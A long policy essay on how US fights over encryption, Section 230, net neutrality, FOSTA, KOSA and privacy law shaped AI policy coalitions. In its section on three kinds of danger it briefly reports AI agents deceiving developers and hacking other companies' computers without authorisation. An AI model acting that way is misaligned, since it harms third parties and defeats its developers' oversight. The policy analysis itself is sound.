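# How earlier fights over platform regulation shaped coalitions in AI policy

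## How alliances pass from one policy fight to the next

On 21 July 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced six bills on artificial intelligence and told the Senate they could not wait. "Congress made a mistake once before," he said, arguing that it had stood aside while social media changed American politics, the economy and childhood, and that it must not do the same with AI. The speech, which his office released as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), covered data centres, jobs, sexual images of children and the testing of the most advanced models.

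Governments, companies and campaigners have argued over how to govern the internet since the early 1990s. The four arguments that matter most here are over encryption, websites' legal immunity, equal treatment of internet traffic, and data protection. Some of the people involved now work on AI policy. How much of today's AI politics did they bring with them? Does what they brought help legislators deal with the gravest dangers of AI, or does it draw attention to the dangers most like those of social media?

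A coalition here means organisations and officials who act together on a policy over time, by agreement or in parallel, whatever their reasons. Two groups that dislike each other but keep pushing for the same bill are a coalition.

### The four fights and three legal terms

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the US government wanted police and intelligence agencies to keep access to encrypted messages, so it promoted key escrow, in which the government or its agent holds a copy of the keys. Software companies, cryptographers and civil liberties groups opposed it.

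Section 230 is the 1996 US law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. Defenders credit it with making forums, review sites and social networks possible, while critics blame it for leaving injured people with nobody to sue.

Net neutrality requires internet providers to treat all lawful traffic alike, so a cable company cannot slow a rival's video service to favour its own. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, has imposed the rule under Democratic presidents and repealed it under a Republican one.

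The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs how organisations collect and use the personal data of people in the European Union. It gives people the right to see and delete their data, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. It also binds foreign companies that serve Europeans, so American firms had to learn it.

Three legal terms recur in these policy fights. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. For example, a US state cannot cap the price of an airline ticket, because a 1978 federal law bars states from regulating air fares. A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, such as a shopkeeper's duty to mop up a spill before a customer slips. A private right of action lets individuals, not only officials, sue under a law. Americans who receive illegal robocalls can sue the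 caller for $500 a call. Without that right, they could only complain to an agency.

### Why an old fight might shape a new one

Path dependence is the way earlier choices limit later ones by making some easier or likelier than others. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, complained that political scientists often used the term to mean little more than that history matters. He tied it to increasing returns, a mechanism from economics in which each step along a path raises the benefit of taking another step the same way, and so makes it harder to leave.

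He illustrates the mechanism with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The chance of red is one half on the first draw. If the first ball is red, the chance rises to two thirds on the second draw, and if that ball is red too, it rises to three quarters on the third. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, a single draw shifts the proportion by less than one percentage point. The mix settles at a proportion that depends largely on the early draws, and starting again would probably produce a different one.

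Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that produce this pattern, and all four are easy to find in lobbying. Set-up costs are high, so a group that has hired telecommunications lawyers and got to know a committee's staff has reason to work with them again. People learn by doing, so the second campaign goes better than the first. Groups gain from coordinating, since a letter with two hundred signatures is easier to organise when the signatories are already on a mailing list. Expectations also reinforce themselves, because donors and legislators back the group they expect others to back.

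The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that serious lock-in should be rare, because investors who see a better option can profit by moving to it. Pierson accepts that this argument has force when firms choose technologies. But nobody can patent a better statute and profit from it. Politicians also have short time horizons, and most legislatures' procedures favour existing law.

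Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls Section 230 a "meta-law", one that settles who will govern an industry but leaves open how. In the *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), given to the Senate Commerce Committee in March, he says that the first such law "often becomes the last major law" because it gives some people the power to resist correction. His history of Section 230 begins with *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, in which a trial court ruled that an online service exposed itself to a publisher's liability by trying to curate its content. Congress reversed that result with Section 230. Publishers had long been liable for everything they printed, while distributors such as booksellers were liable only for material they knew to be harmful. In 1997 a federal appeals court ended that distinction for platforms in *Zeran v.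 America Online*, which left them immune even if someone had told them about a specific harm and they had done nothing.

Carson was arguing against proposals to preempt state AI laws, so he had reason to stress how hard such choices are to undo. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill that would put a duty of care on platforms used by minors, passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 and never got a vote in the House, according to the newsletter Wake Up To Politics. That supports his point. But the same newsletter reports that juries in Los Angeles and Santa Fe have found Meta and YouTube liable for harming young people, so departing from the 1996 approach has been slow and difficult, though possible.

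Warner's speech fits Pierson's narrow definition less neatly because Warner was reacting against an earlier choice. Pierson separates out cases where past events matter because they provoke a reaction in another direction. The platform fights could therefore have shaped AI policy either because people reused what they had built or because they regretted earlier choices and tried to do the opposite.

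### How laws make their own supporters

Policy feedback is the effect of existing laws on later politics, including the interest groups those laws create. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider saw it in tariffs in the 1930s. A tariff lets some industries grow that could not survive without it, and these industries become "the fighting legions behind the policy", a phrase quoted in The Hill's *Policy creates politics*. Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* identifies two ways in which laws affect later politics. They distribute resources and incentives, and they give people information and cues for interpreting the political world.

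Laws can create expertise as well as interests. According to EconoFact, the American environmental laws of the 1980s that let firms trade pollution permits left behind infrastructure and a community of experts in government that the "cap-and-trade" climate proposals of the 2000s could draw on. GDPR did something similar by requiring many organisations to appoint data protection officers. Because these officers assess the risks of data processing, they are well placed to assess the risks of AI, and they have a professional interest in laws that require such assessments.

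### Old coalitions and unformed ones

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith began developing the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s, which explains who allies with whom. Its unit of analysis is the policy subsystem, made up of the committees, agencies, interest groups and experts who regularly deal with one subject. Within a subsystem, people who share "policy core" beliefs, such as how far the state should intervene or whose welfare comes first, tend to work together for a decade or more. They may disagree over "secondary aspects", such as whether a fine or a label is the better tool, and still stay allies.

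This describes established issues better than new ones. *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Garic, 2025) estimates that a new subsystem can take up to a decade to mature. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) describes two possibilities in the meantime. If an existing subsystem absorbs the new issue, its old coalitions reappear around it. If the issue forms its own subsystem, the likely result is "coalitions of convenience", held together by a common opponent or material interest as much as by belief.

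Researchers surveyed the organisations involved in three new issues in Switzerland: fracking (22 organisations), food waste (47) and antibiotic resistance (37). They grouped the organisations by belief, then asked each one which others it strongly coordinated with. Shared core beliefs predicted rather little of this coordination. On antibiotics, five organisations, including the farmers' association and the pharmacists, opposed nearly all market regulation. These five reported working with 24% of their possible partners in the opposing camp, while members of that camp reported working with only 16% of their possible partners within it.

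These are small samples from a country known for consensus. Ingold and colleagues note that shared beliefs predict alliances better where politics is adversarial, so coalitions may become fixed sooner in Washington than in Bern. The evidence so far suggests that coalitions on AI are still unformed, and *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes state legislation between 2019 and 2022 that way. If that is right, it matters a good deal which committees and groups take up AI. The framework predicts that those handling children's online safety, for example, would bring their old alliances with them.

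### What would count as inheritance

An inheritance from the platform fights should leave four traces.

The plainest sign that an alliance has carried over is that the same organisations appear in both fights. In March 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing to mark thirty years of Section 230. According to Tech Policy Press, the law's critics at the hearing were Carson, from an AI policy group, and Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that sues platforms on behalf of families. One hearing is weak evidence of an alliance, because committees choose their own witnesses. Showing an alliance would also take repeated joint letters, shared staff or shared funding.

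The same legislators and committees should also appear in both fights. Warner introduced the Kids Off Social Media Act before he backed the GUARD Act, a bill that would ban AI companions for minors (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law used a hearing in May 2026 to press the case for KOSA (transcribed in Lennett, 2026, *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA*). In the same subcommittee in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media" (Gizmodo, *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media*).

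Shared arguments are the weakest evidence that an alliance carried over from an earlier fight, since people may repeat an argument simply because the new case resembles the old one. Senator Maria Cantwell used almost Warner's words about the "same mistake" in remarks on children and chatbots that appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*, and OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported a state senator there talking of "missing the boat". *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares the two technologies feature by feature. Both moderate content by methods that users cannot inspect, and conservatives have accused the makers of both of political bias. But a social network connects people to one another, whereas a chatbot talks with the user itself. When legislators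 apply an argument to AI that fits social media but fits AI badly, the better explanation is that they carried it over from the earlier fight.

The last trace of the platform fights is in the legal tools proposed for AI. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said of AI agents that "they're a product" and that whoever makes one recklessly should pay for the damage. Product liability is far older than the internet, so its use here counts as inherited only if the drafters took it from the lawsuits against social media companies. Two of the witnesses, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, came from organisations that test advanced AI models and have no history in the platform fights. A third, Paul Ohm, is a Georgetown law professor who has written on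 privacy for years, and he recommended older tools: state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices.

### Other explanations for the same alliances

Party ideology alone may explain the alignments. If it does, votes on AI should split as they did on net neutrality, with Democrats for rules and Republicans against, and members should follow their leaders regardless of what they once said about Facebook. The September hearing largely fit this prediction, as most Republicans on the panel stayed close to President Trump's position and Democrats asked for mandatory standards. Hawley, a Republican, was an exception. He and Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already pressed for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI, one of several cross-party efforts that Solender (2026) lists in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Solender also suggests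 a cause unrelated to the 1990s. Several of those efforts appeared within a week of public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Congress tends to cooperate in a crisis.

If present business interest drives lobbying, companies will take whatever position suits the products they sell now. Comparing older and younger firms helps test this. Google and Meta spent years defending Section 230, while OpenAI, founded at the end of 2015, was too young for most of those fights. If all three lobby alike on AI, current interest is the better explanation. A company that kept its old position after its business changed would be evidence that past fights still shape its lobbying.

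Rivalry with China may also shape these alliances. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa told the same hearing that the country must not "fall behind China". If that fear drives the alliances, people who worked together on children's safety would be expected to split over AI according to how they see the race, rather than by party. But the argument can be used to support either side. Warner also invoked China, to argue for mandatory testing of the most advanced models.

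### Three kinds of danger

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or comparably large damage. For example, someone could use an AI model to design a pathogen and then release it, in which case the model would have done what its user asked.

Alignment-specific risk is the part of the risk that comes from an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, including by deceiving them. A small example is an agent that breaks into another company's computers when neither its developer nor its user wanted it to. According to Roll Call, AI companies had disclosed several hacks by their own models before the September hearing. Such a case becomes catastrophic only if the system is capable enough and nobody stops it.

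Harms to a product's users are another category, closer to the harms at issue in the platform fights. The Miami Herald describes Senate hearings on children who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. Such a case has a victim, a family who can testify and a company to sue. In late April 2026 the Judiciary Committee voted unanimously for a Hawley bill that would ban companion chatbots for minors. The bill would not address pathogens or agents that escape control.

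Legislators do not always treat the three separately. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill covers "adverse AI incidents", which can include loss of control, a foreign adversary using a system as a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market.

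## The American fights over encryption, Section 230 and net neutrality, 1993 to 2022

In the 1990s technology companies and civil liberties groups joined forces against the US government, and they remained mostly allied for about twenty years. Software firms wanted to sell products without official interference, while campaigners cared about privacy and free speech. Government orders on how to build products threatened both interests, so the two groups signed the same letters and backed the same lawsuits. They began to disagree when the debate turned to what the companies were doing to their own users. By 2022 they opposed each other on some bills but still worked together on others.

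### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a microchip that would sit inside a telephone and scramble its calls. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) promised strong encryption to law-abiding people and continued wiretaps to the police. Use of the chip was voluntary, but the Attorney General planned to buy several thousand of the devices, and *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) says officials hoped government orders would make Clipper the standard.

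Under the scheme, a form of key escrow, every chip carried its own secret key. The government would split a copy of that key in two and give one half to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the other to the Treasury, so that neither could decrypt anything alone. At the start of each call, the chip sent a short packet containing its serial number and a scrambled copy of the key for that call. Police with a wiretap order would record the call, read the serial number and take the order to both agencies. They would then join the two halves of the chip's key and use it to recover the key for the call.

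The cipher itself was strong. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had chosen one with 80-bit keys, while the usual commercial cipher of the day had 56-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker would have about 17 million times as many to search. A panel of outside experts estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of cracking the new cipher to fall to what cracking the old one cost in 1993.

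Whitfield Diffie, who had co-invented public-key cryptography in the 1970s, argued that its great merit was to let people communicate securely without trusting anyone else with their keys, and that Clipper's key escrow required that trust again. Companies disliked having a single supplier and feared that the voluntary standard would become compulsory. Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont doubted that any sophisticated criminal would use a code whose keys the government held. When NIST asked for public comments, 2 of the 320 replies were favourable.

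The opposition to Clipper grew out of an existing alliance, the Digital Privacy and Security Working Group, which brought together computer and telephone companies and privacy advocates. The director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, chaired it, and EFF dated its origins to almost a decade earlier. In December 1993 the group wrote to President Clinton. The signatories included Apple, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and some twenty others. They said they would tentatively accept Clipper, but only as a voluntary alternative to the encryption people already used, and they asked Clinton to let companies export rival products.

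Some journalists called this a deal, which McCandlish (1993) denied when circulating the letter from EFF in *DPSWG Crypto-Policy Statement to White House*. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a smaller group, objected even to a voluntary chip. It sent its own letter (CPSR 1993), and in January it gathered more than three dozen cryptographers and privacy experts to demand that Clinton drop the scheme. Over 50,000 people signed a later petition, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The alliance was therefore divided over whether to bargain with the government, even when nearly everyone opposed it.

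In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how to defeat the Clipper scheme. A receiving chip accepted a call only if the packet passed a check on a 16-bit number, so about one random packet in 65,000 would pass. A user could have a computer try random packets until one worked, then make a strongly encrypted call whose packet was useless to the police. AT&T was one of the scheme's few commercial partners and had agreed to put Clipper in its telephones. A poll that spring had found that 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

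In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required telephone companies to keep their new digital networks open to wiretaps, as the FBI wanted. Privacy advocates negotiated a clause that frees carriers from having to decrypt what their customers encrypt. Many supporters of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thought that Jerry Berman, who had led its work in Washington, had conceded too much. He left and founded the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which stayed close to Congress and to industry.

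### Export controls and the claim that code is speech

The government still controlled encryption exports. Until 1996 the State Department listed strong encryption as a munition and usually refused export licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made weaker versions for foreign customers. Many smaller firms could not afford to make two versions, so the controls also weakened the encryption Americans could buy.

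Campaigners challenged the rules in court. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked to export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk of the code printed in it. Officials allowed the book but not the disk. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would need a licence to "export" the program, his paper about it and even a plain-English description. It later dropped the requirement for the paper.

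Bernstein's lawyers, led by Cindy Cohn, who later ran EFF, argued that requiring an export licence was a prior restraint, a rule that people must get official permission before speaking. American courts treat prior restraints as the gravest kind of interference with free speech. The government replied that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges rejected that argument, reasoning that programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for computers, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. They found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no firm deadline and no appeal to a court.

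The judges gave no opinion on object code, the form that a computer runs. In September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case, and a two-sentence order, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), withdrew the earlier opinion. In Karn's case a judge had upheld the regulations without deciding whether code is speech. In 2000 an appeals court gave source code constitutional protection in a third case, *Junger v. Daley*. Campaigners still quote Bernstein for the principle that code is speech, but the cases settled less than the slogan suggests.

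Bernstein's supporters are better evidence of the alliance than the legal precedent his case set. The ACLU, EPIC, CDT and Human Rights Watch filed a joint brief with the National Association of Manufacturers and the Free Congress Foundation, a conservative group. RSA Data Security, which sold encryption, joined a separate brief. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications firms, helped start Americans for Computer Privacy to fight the same controls in Congress.

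Two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion, the White House announced that it would lift almost all limits on exporting retail encryption. Kehl and colleagues credit years of coordinated pressure, and 258 members of the House, a majority, had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. The market probably contributed as much. By June 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or sold encryption products. One study estimated that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. Campaigners who concluded from this victory that they could beat the security agencies had won it with most of American industry on their side.

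### Section 230 and *Zeran*

The alliance's other major success, Section 230, began with a dispute over online pornography. In February 1995 Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, proposed making it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Internet companies and free speech groups opposed the proposal. Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, offered the House the alternative that became Section 230.

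The amendment was a response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, which had left Prodigy facing a $200 million claim because it screened its bulletin boards. CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums, had escaped liability in an earlier libel case. The amendment shielded services from liability for users' posts and barred courts from penalising them for removing offensive material in good faith.

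No member claimed the time set aside for opponents when the House debated the Cox-Wyden amendment on 4 August 1995. In the Congressional Record's *Text of Debate and Roll Call Vote from HR 1978* (1995), Cox warns against a "Federal Computer Commission" with an army of bureaucrats, and Wyden holds up filtering software that parents could buy in a shop. Zoe Lofgren, who represented a Silicon Valley district, compared Exon's approach to blaming the mailman for the contents of a plain brown envelope. The House voted 420 to 4. Congress then passed both proposals in one law, the Communications Decency Act, and the ACLU sued the same day. EFF, other civil liberties organisations and industry groups joined the case. In 1997, EFF recounts, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down Exon's indecency rules and left Section 230 standing, so a clause written to accompany those rules became a general liability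 shield.

That November, the ruling in *Zeran v. America Online* made clear how general Section 230's protection was. In April 1995, days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, an unknown person posted an advertisement on an America Online bulletin board for T-shirts joking about the dead. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with it, but he received a flood of abuse and death threats. AOL took down the first advertisement, but new ones appeared, and Zeran sued the company over its delay in removing them. His lawyers argued that Section 230 protected a company only until someone told it that a message was defamatory.

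Chief Judge Wilkinson's reasoning has shaped the law ever since. If a complaint created liability, a company would have to investigate and make a legal judgement on every complaint. It would risk a lawsuit by leaving a message up and almost nothing by taking it down, so anyone who disliked a message could get it removed by complaining. He wrote, in a passage that EFF reproduces, that with millions of postings the threat of liability would have "an obvious chilling effect". The reasoning is strong, but it left Zeran with no remedy against the only party he could identify, and every later campaign to cut back Section 230 has had plaintiffs in his position.

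### Copyright and the defeat of SOPA

Copyright owners got more protection than Zeran did. A 1998 copyright law protects an online service only if it promptly removes infringing material once it knows of it, according to *Restoring US Leadership on Digital Policy*, a report from ITIF, a think tank that favours light regulation. Copyright therefore uses the notice system that Wilkinson thought unworkable for libel, though it leads to some abusive complaints. The system did little against overseas pirate sites, which ignored American notices.

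Hollywood studios, record companies and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted more. Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican, introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in October 2011, after Leahy introduced a Senate counterpart. The bill would have let the Justice Department seek court orders against foreign sites. Internet providers would have had to stop directing customers to those sites, search engines to drop them from results, and payment and advertising companies to stop doing business with them.

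Google, Facebook, Mozilla, EFF, CDT and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on telecommunications and copyright, opposed the bills. Engineers warned that blocking sites this way would interfere with efforts to make the internet's address system more secure. On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia closed its English-language site for a day, thousands of smaller sites did the same, and about seven million people signed Google's petition. Sponsors withdrew their names within hours. On 20 January leaders in both chambers shelved the bills.

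Some of the legislators had changed sides since the 1990s. Leahy had been one of Clipper's sharpest critics. Bob Goodlatte of Virginia, who had led the House campaign for encryption exports and spoken in favour of the Cox-Wyden amendment, co-sponsored SOPA. Wyden and Lofgren opposed it, consistent with their records. The outside groups were more consistent than the politicians, which suggests that organisations kept the alliance together from one fight to the next.

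### Net neutrality and the groups it built

When campaigners fought Clipper and the indecency rules in the 1990s, they told the government to leave the internet alone. In the net neutrality fight, they wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate it. The two positions had already appeared in the 1995 debate, when Cox said that his amendment would keep the FCC away from the internet. Edward Markey of Massachusetts supported the amendment but had reservations about that part, which Congress later dropped. Markey went on to write some of the first net neutrality bills.

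The legal dispute was over how to classify broadband. American law treats a telephone company as a common carrier, which must serve everybody on fair terms. It regulates an "information service" far more lightly, and in 2002 the FCC put cable broadband in that category. In 2007 Comcast, the largest cable company, was interfering with customers' file sharing. Public Knowledge and Free Press, a media reform group founded in 2003, complained to the FCC, which ordered Comcast to stop. A court overturned the order in April 2010 because the agency had no clear power to make it.

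In December 2010 the FCC's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans and adopted general rules against blocking and unreasonable discrimination, with weaker rules for mobile networks. Verizon sued. In January 2014 a federal appeals court threw out the main rules because the FCC was treating broadband providers like common carriers without classifying them as such. The agency first proposed a replacement that would have let providers sell faster delivery on commercially reasonable terms. It received nearly four million comments, most of them hostile. President Obama endorsed full common-carrier status that November, and in February 2015 the FCC adopted it by 3 votes to 2 and banned blocking, slowing and paid priority. In December 2017, under a Republican majority, the FCC repealed the rules, again by 3 to 2, after receiving more than 20 million comments, many of them fake. It also tried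 to stop states from writing their own rules, which led to years of litigation.

AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and their trade associations opposed the 2015 net neutrality rules, as did nearly all Republicans in Congress. Democrats, Netflix and small internet companies such as Etsy and Kickstarter supported them, along with four advocacy groups that became lasting participants in technology policy. Free Press and Public Knowledge wrote the legal filings and knew the FCC well. Demand Progress, co-founded by the programmer Aaron Swartz in 2010, and Fight for the Future, founded in 2011, had grown during the campaign against SOPA and could generate millions of emails to Congress in a day. In September 2014 they got thousands of websites to display the spinning wheel of a slow-loading page.

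Google was a less reliable partner. In August 2010 it and Verizon proposed exempting mobile networks from most net neutrality rules, and Free Press's supporters protested outside Google's headquarters. By 2014 Google and Facebook, now large enough to pay for fast delivery if they had to, were leaving most of the campaigning to smaller firms.

Danielle Kehl said in Inside Sources' *The Battle Over Encryption Backdoors Started in the 90s* (2015) that the alliance against Clipper "set an example" for the net neutrality campaign. She worked at the Open Technology Institute, which campaigned on both issues, so hers is a participant's view. Similar tactics are weak evidence of a link, because any group can copy a petition. Careers are stronger evidence. Alan Davidson, who as a CDT lawyer told Congress in the 1990s that export controls were futile, opened Google's Washington office in 2005. In 2022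 he took charge of the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications.

### Apple, the FBI and a new way to argue about encryption

The old alliance held together when the encryption dispute returned. In December 2015 Syed Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI could not unlock his iPhone. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's defences against repeated passcode guesses. The Justice Department relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute from 1789. Apple refused, and its lawyers argued, as Bernstein's had, that code is speech and that the government could not compel the company to write it. They also warned that a tool made for one phone would work on others.

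Google, Microsoft, Facebook, EFF and the ACLU filed briefs supporting Apple when the FBI sought its help unlocking a phone. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* traces the case back to the Clipper dispute. The previous June, the House had voted overwhelmingly to deny funding for encryption backdoors, according to Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015). The government withdrew in March after an outside firm found a way into the phone, and no higher court ruled on the question. Apple's side had less public support than Clipper's opponents had in 1994, and about half of Americans told pollsters that Apple should help the FBI.

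Officials then changed their approach. In 2019 Attorney General William Barr pressed Facebook to delay encrypting its Messenger service, arguing mainly that the company reported millions of child abuse images a year and would no longer see most of them. In March 2020 Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the EARN IT Act. Under the bill, a commission under the Attorney General would write best practices for preventing child sexual exploitation, and companies would have to follow them to keep their Section 230 protection against claims over abusive images. Barr could have used the commission to discourage end-to-end encryption without asking Congress to ban it.

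EFF, the ACLU and CDT objected to the EARN IT Act, and senators rewrote it in the summer of 2020. The new version made its best practices for companies voluntary but let states and victims sue companies over images of child sexual abuse. An amendment from Senator Leahy protected companies from liability merely for offering encryption. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2022 with a weaker protection that let plaintiffs use a company's encryption as evidence against it, and more than 60 groups opposed that version. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill in both years, but the full Senate never voted on it. EARN IT combined encryption, Section 230 and children's safety in one proposal, which gave prosecutors and child protection groups a reason to work together against the old alliance of civil liberties groups and technology companies.

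### FOSTA, the first large cut into Section 230

By then Congress had already narrowed Section 230. Backpage.com carried classified advertisements, many for prostitution and some for trafficked children. Three women sued the site because traffickers had sold them through it when they were girls. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred their claims and advised them to go to the legislature instead. In January 2017 Senate investigators reported that Backpage had edited advertisements to remove words that revealed the victims' ages.

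Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, led the effort in the House. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Blumenthal led it in the Senate. Trafficking survivors, their parents, state attorneys general and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation campaigned with them. Oracle and IBM, which had signed the 1993 encryption letter alongside EFF, also supported the Senate bill. Neither company depended much on users' posts, and Oracle had been in litigation with Google for years. The Internet Association, which represented Google and Facebook, opposed the bill at first but endorsed a revised text in November 2017. Facebook was under heavy criticism over Russian interference in the 2016 election and was reluctant to fight trafficking victims.

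This left EFF, the ACLU and sex workers' groups without their richest partners. These groups argued that sites would remove lawful speech to avoid risk, and that sex workers would lose a way to screen clients. On 27 February 2018 the House adopted an amendment by Mimi Walters of California that combined Wagner's and Portman's approaches. ProPublica's *House Vote 90* records a vote of 308 to 107, with 61 Republicans and 46 Democrats against, so party explains little. The whole bill, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), passed the House 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2, with Wyden voting against it.

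FOSTA made it a federal crime to run a site with intent to promote prostitution, and removed sites' immunity from some trafficking claims by victims and states. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote. Federal agents seized Backpage under existing laws five days before President Trump signed the bill, and by 2021 prosecutors had used the new crime in one known case. Critics take this as proof that the law was unnecessary and did harm. Supporters say it let courts hear victims' claims without destroying the internet. Politicians in Washington drew the simpler lesson that a bill about children and exploitation could beat both the companies and the civil liberties groups, and that the companies would give way first.

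### Republican anger over moderation

Republicans had generally agreed with Cox's warning about bureaucrats. In 2015, according to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, 72% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2018, 64% of Republicans believed that social media platforms favoured liberal views. They objected to the part of Section 230 that protects a company when it removes material.

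In 2019 Hawley, then a new senator, proposed that large platforms lose immunity unless they could satisfy federal regulators that they moderated without political bias. Similar bills followed, and *Section 230 Retrospective* (Cox, 2022) lists several with "censorship" in their titles. Cox (2020) observes that sponsors of these bills usually praised the original law and blamed the courts and the platforms for distorting it. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him. After his supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter and Facebook banned him. Texas and Florida then passed laws restricting moderation.

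Democrats also wanted to change Section 230, but for nearly the opposite reason. They thought platforms removed too little material such as false claims about vaccines, harassment and discriminatory advertising. CSIS calls the bans a point of no return. That seems right for moderation but too strong for technology policy as a whole, because the two parties could still agree on bills about children. Campaigners who had defended the platforms' legal protection had also started to worry about the platforms. The ACLU said that the companies' unchecked power to remove people should worry everyone.

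### KOSA

In September 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave the press thousands of internal documents. Some described the company's research on Instagram, in which 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said the app made them feel worse. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had fought net neutrality for years, led the Senate subcommittee that heard her testimony. In February 2022 they introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

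The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) included a duty of care covering particular harms, including suicide, eating disorders, addiction and sexual exploitation. It also required safer default settings, parental controls and yearly outside audits. The bill mostly avoided Section 230 by regulating how companies design their products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general would enforce it, and private parties could not sue under it.

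Parents whose children had died became the best-known advocates of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), along with Fairplay, a group that opposes marketing to children. In November 2022 more than 90 organisations, including Fight for the Future, EFF and the ACLU, wrote to Senate leaders against the bill. They feared that a hostile attorney general would treat information for gay and transgender teenagers as harmful. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, also opposed the bill. These groups and NetChoice were a coalition only in the sense that they acted in parallel, and some of the same campaigners spent that year lobbying for an antitrust bill against the largest platforms. Supporters failed to attach KOSA to the year-end spending bill.

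### Why the federal privacy bill stalled

A privacy law should have been easier to agree on, since both parties wanted a national one. California passed its own in June 2018, weeks after the EU's GDPR took effect, and Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut had followed by mid-2022. Businesses wanted one national rule to replace the five state laws, while consumer groups wanted rights for people in the other 45 states.

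In June 2022 Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, and two Republicans, Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Roger Wicker, published the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA). It would have limited companies to the data they needed for a stated purpose, banned discriminatory uses and required the largest data holders to assess their algorithms for harm. As a compromise, Republicans and business would get preemption of most state privacy laws in exchange for a private right of action, which Democrats and consumer groups wanted. Business feared that right because Illinois residents can sue over the misuse of fingerprints and facial scans for at least $1,000 a violation, and Facebook had settled one such case for $650 million.

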